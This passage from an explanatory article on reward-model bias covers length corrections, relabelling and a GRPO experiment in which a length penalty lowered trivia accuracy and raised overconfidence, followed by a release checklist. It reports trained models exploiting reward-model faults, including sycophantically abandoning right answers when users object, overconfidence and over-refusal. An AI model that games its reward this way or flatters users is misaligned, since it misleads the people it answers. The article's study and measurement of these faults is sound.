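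The researchers attribute this to the loss of length as a shortcut, since the longer answer won most of their test pairs. That is probably part of it, but the reward model could also have become worse at recognising useful detail. The overall figures can't distinguish the two.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested another fitted correction, developed by Huang and colleagues, which estimates the average reward at each length across all prompts and subtracts it. On general prompts, this cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But within prompts it rose from 0.103 to 0.116, which is a problem for best-of-N selection because it compares only answers to the same prompt.

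Suppose prompts asking for essays get long answers with high scores, and prompts asking for a date get short answers with low scores. Reward and length will correlate across prompts even if length has no effect on how the reward model scores essays on the same prompt. Subtracting the overall trend of reward with length then penalises the longer of two essays for no reason.

In the tests, the correction lowered one reward model's accuracy at selecting solutions to maths problems from 71.5% to 67.9%, though most changes were smaller. The researchers used the same untuned settings for every reward model. The alternative correction that did better in their comparison came from *One Bias After Another*, which has some of the same authors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

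Relabelling changes the recorded choices. For one experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the human labels on 8,000 pairs with their reward model's predictions before training with DPO. This takes little effort, but it passes on any other biases the reward model has. Relabelling is safer when a verified source determines the right choice.

A team can correct its labels statistically if the annotators read both answers carefully and length only decided the close calls, because the labels still contain good judgments that the correction can recover. If the annotators didn't check the facts, the team should return to them, because a confident answer can receive the same label whether it is true or false, and a correction based on length or tone can't separate the two cases.

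| Repair | Better than new judgments when | Return to annotators when |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing or reweighting | Length mostly tipped close calls, and the team has plenty of pairs | The longer answers often won on content |
| Fitted correction | The reward model is already trained, and within-prompt tests confirm the correction | The correction lowers accuracy where detail matters |
| Counter-example pairs | A rewrite can add the fault to a losing answer and change little else | Recognising the fault requires facts nobody has checked |
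| Relabelling | A verified source settles the affected pairs | The choice depends on judgment or an unclear rule |

Reweighting by the validity of the user's claim, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend, can't correct a wrong label. If annotators endorsed the false claim in most of the relevant pairs, giving those pairs more weight would make the reward model worse.

### How fixing one fault can worsen another

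A successful length correction can still produce a worse language model. Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this by training a Llama model of 3 billion parameters with an open reward model and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt relative to one another. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 reward points for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran the training four times at each setting. The table shows the averages.

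| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence in trivia answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

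The penalty shortened answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But with the larger penalty, the model got far more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. Training without a penalty left both figures almost unchanged, which suggests the penalty caused the changes. Sycophancy (last row) didn't change significantly, but the model already abandoned most of its right answers before training, so there was less room for an increase.

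Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as overconfidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. A team that measured only stated confidence would have missed most of the damage.

The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already tend to mark down. They didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, or whether the penalised model refused more questions. Results varied between runs, and the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the larger penalty was 29% to 52%. The experiment used one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts, with answers capped at 256 tokens during training.

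Their theory explains why the side effects depend on the model. In a simplified case, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and these features follow a normal distribution in the base model's answers, each with a variance of 1. If w is the weight of the KL penalty (1/β in the earlier formula), removing length from the reward changes the trained model's average confidence and quality by

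$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence})}{w} \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality})}{w}$$

The covariances describe how the features vary together in the base model's answers. If longer answers hedge more, so that length and confidence have a covariance of −0.5, removing a length reward of weight w = 1 raises confidence by half a standard deviation. If longer answers are also better, with a covariance of 0.5 between length and quality, quality falls by the same amount. The Reddit answers suggest a similar risk for sycophancy, since a length penalty could make agreeing answers more common where they are shorter.

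These effects depend on the base model, so a fixed test set can miss them. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four base models that give different results with the same reward model, correction and test set. The correction works cleanly for one and lowers quality for another, but every test-set score is the same for all four, even if the true quality of each test answer is known. To see the difference, a team has to use the corrected reward model to select answers or train a model, then measure the resulting answers.

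The researchers call a harmful or useless correction "bias substitution" if it also changes another unwanted feature. Their formal definition counts changes in either direction, so it includes cases where the other feature becomes less common. A team should therefore report the direction of each change.

None of the 30 published corrections surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such side effects. Twelve reported that the trained or selected answers had improved, but didn't report the full set of other features. None measured confidence in those answers.

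A team should measure length, confidence, agreement and accuracy together, before and after any repair. To do so, it can use the original and the corrected reward model to produce answers to the same prompts, through best-of-N selection or a short training run. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two base models of different origins.

They also recommend comparing the spread of reward scores before and after a correction. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the weight of the KL penalty, so a correction can seem to reduce a fault only because it weakens the training. If a full correction lowers accuracy, the team can try removing only a quarter or half of the length effect. If accuracy then improves, the full correction probably went too far.

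### A release checklist

The team should set its thresholds before it sees the results and use enough test questions to detect the changes it cares about. If accuracy is near 50%, about 4,400 questions per model give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point fall. Fewer are enough if both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right. Training runs can differ as much as they did in the GRPO experiment, so the team should repeat the run before trusting a small change.

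Most of the thresholds below are judgments that a team should adapt to its product. The sourced figures show what others measured or recommended.

| Quantity to measure | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels** | | |
| How often annotators choose the first-shown answer | 95% interval includes 50% | Random order implies 50%; the interval is a judgment |
| Difference between the two error rates on control pairs, for each fault | Under 10 points | Judgment |
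| Win rate of an answer with 200 extra words, at equal independently rated quality | At most 55%, or b_L of 0.10 | Judgment |
| How often annotators choose a confident error over a correct answer | Under 20% | Judgment |
| How often annotators choose to endorse a false claim instead of correcting it | Under 20% | Judgment |
| **Reward model** | | |
| How often the faulty answer scores higher, for each fault | Under 20% | Judgment; on a related test, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time |
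| Size of the correlation between reward and length within prompts | No larger after a correction | Judgment; it rose from 0.103 to 0.116 in the test by Lamparth and colleagues |
| Standard deviation of reward scores | Within 10% of its earlier value, or adjust the weight of the KL penalty | Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting it; 10% is a judgment |
| **Trained model** | | |
| Number of base models tested | At least two, of different origins | Recommendation by Lamparth and colleagues |
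| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | Falls by less than 3 points | Judgment |
| Stated confidence minus accuracy | Rises by less than 3 points | Judgment; it rose by 19 in the GRPO experiment |
| Agreement with false claims | No significant rise | Judgment |
| Agreement with true claims | No significant fall | Judgment |
| Answer length | No fixed target; read a sample of answers that became much longer or shorter | Judgment |
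| Refusals of reasonable requests | No significant rise | Judgment |
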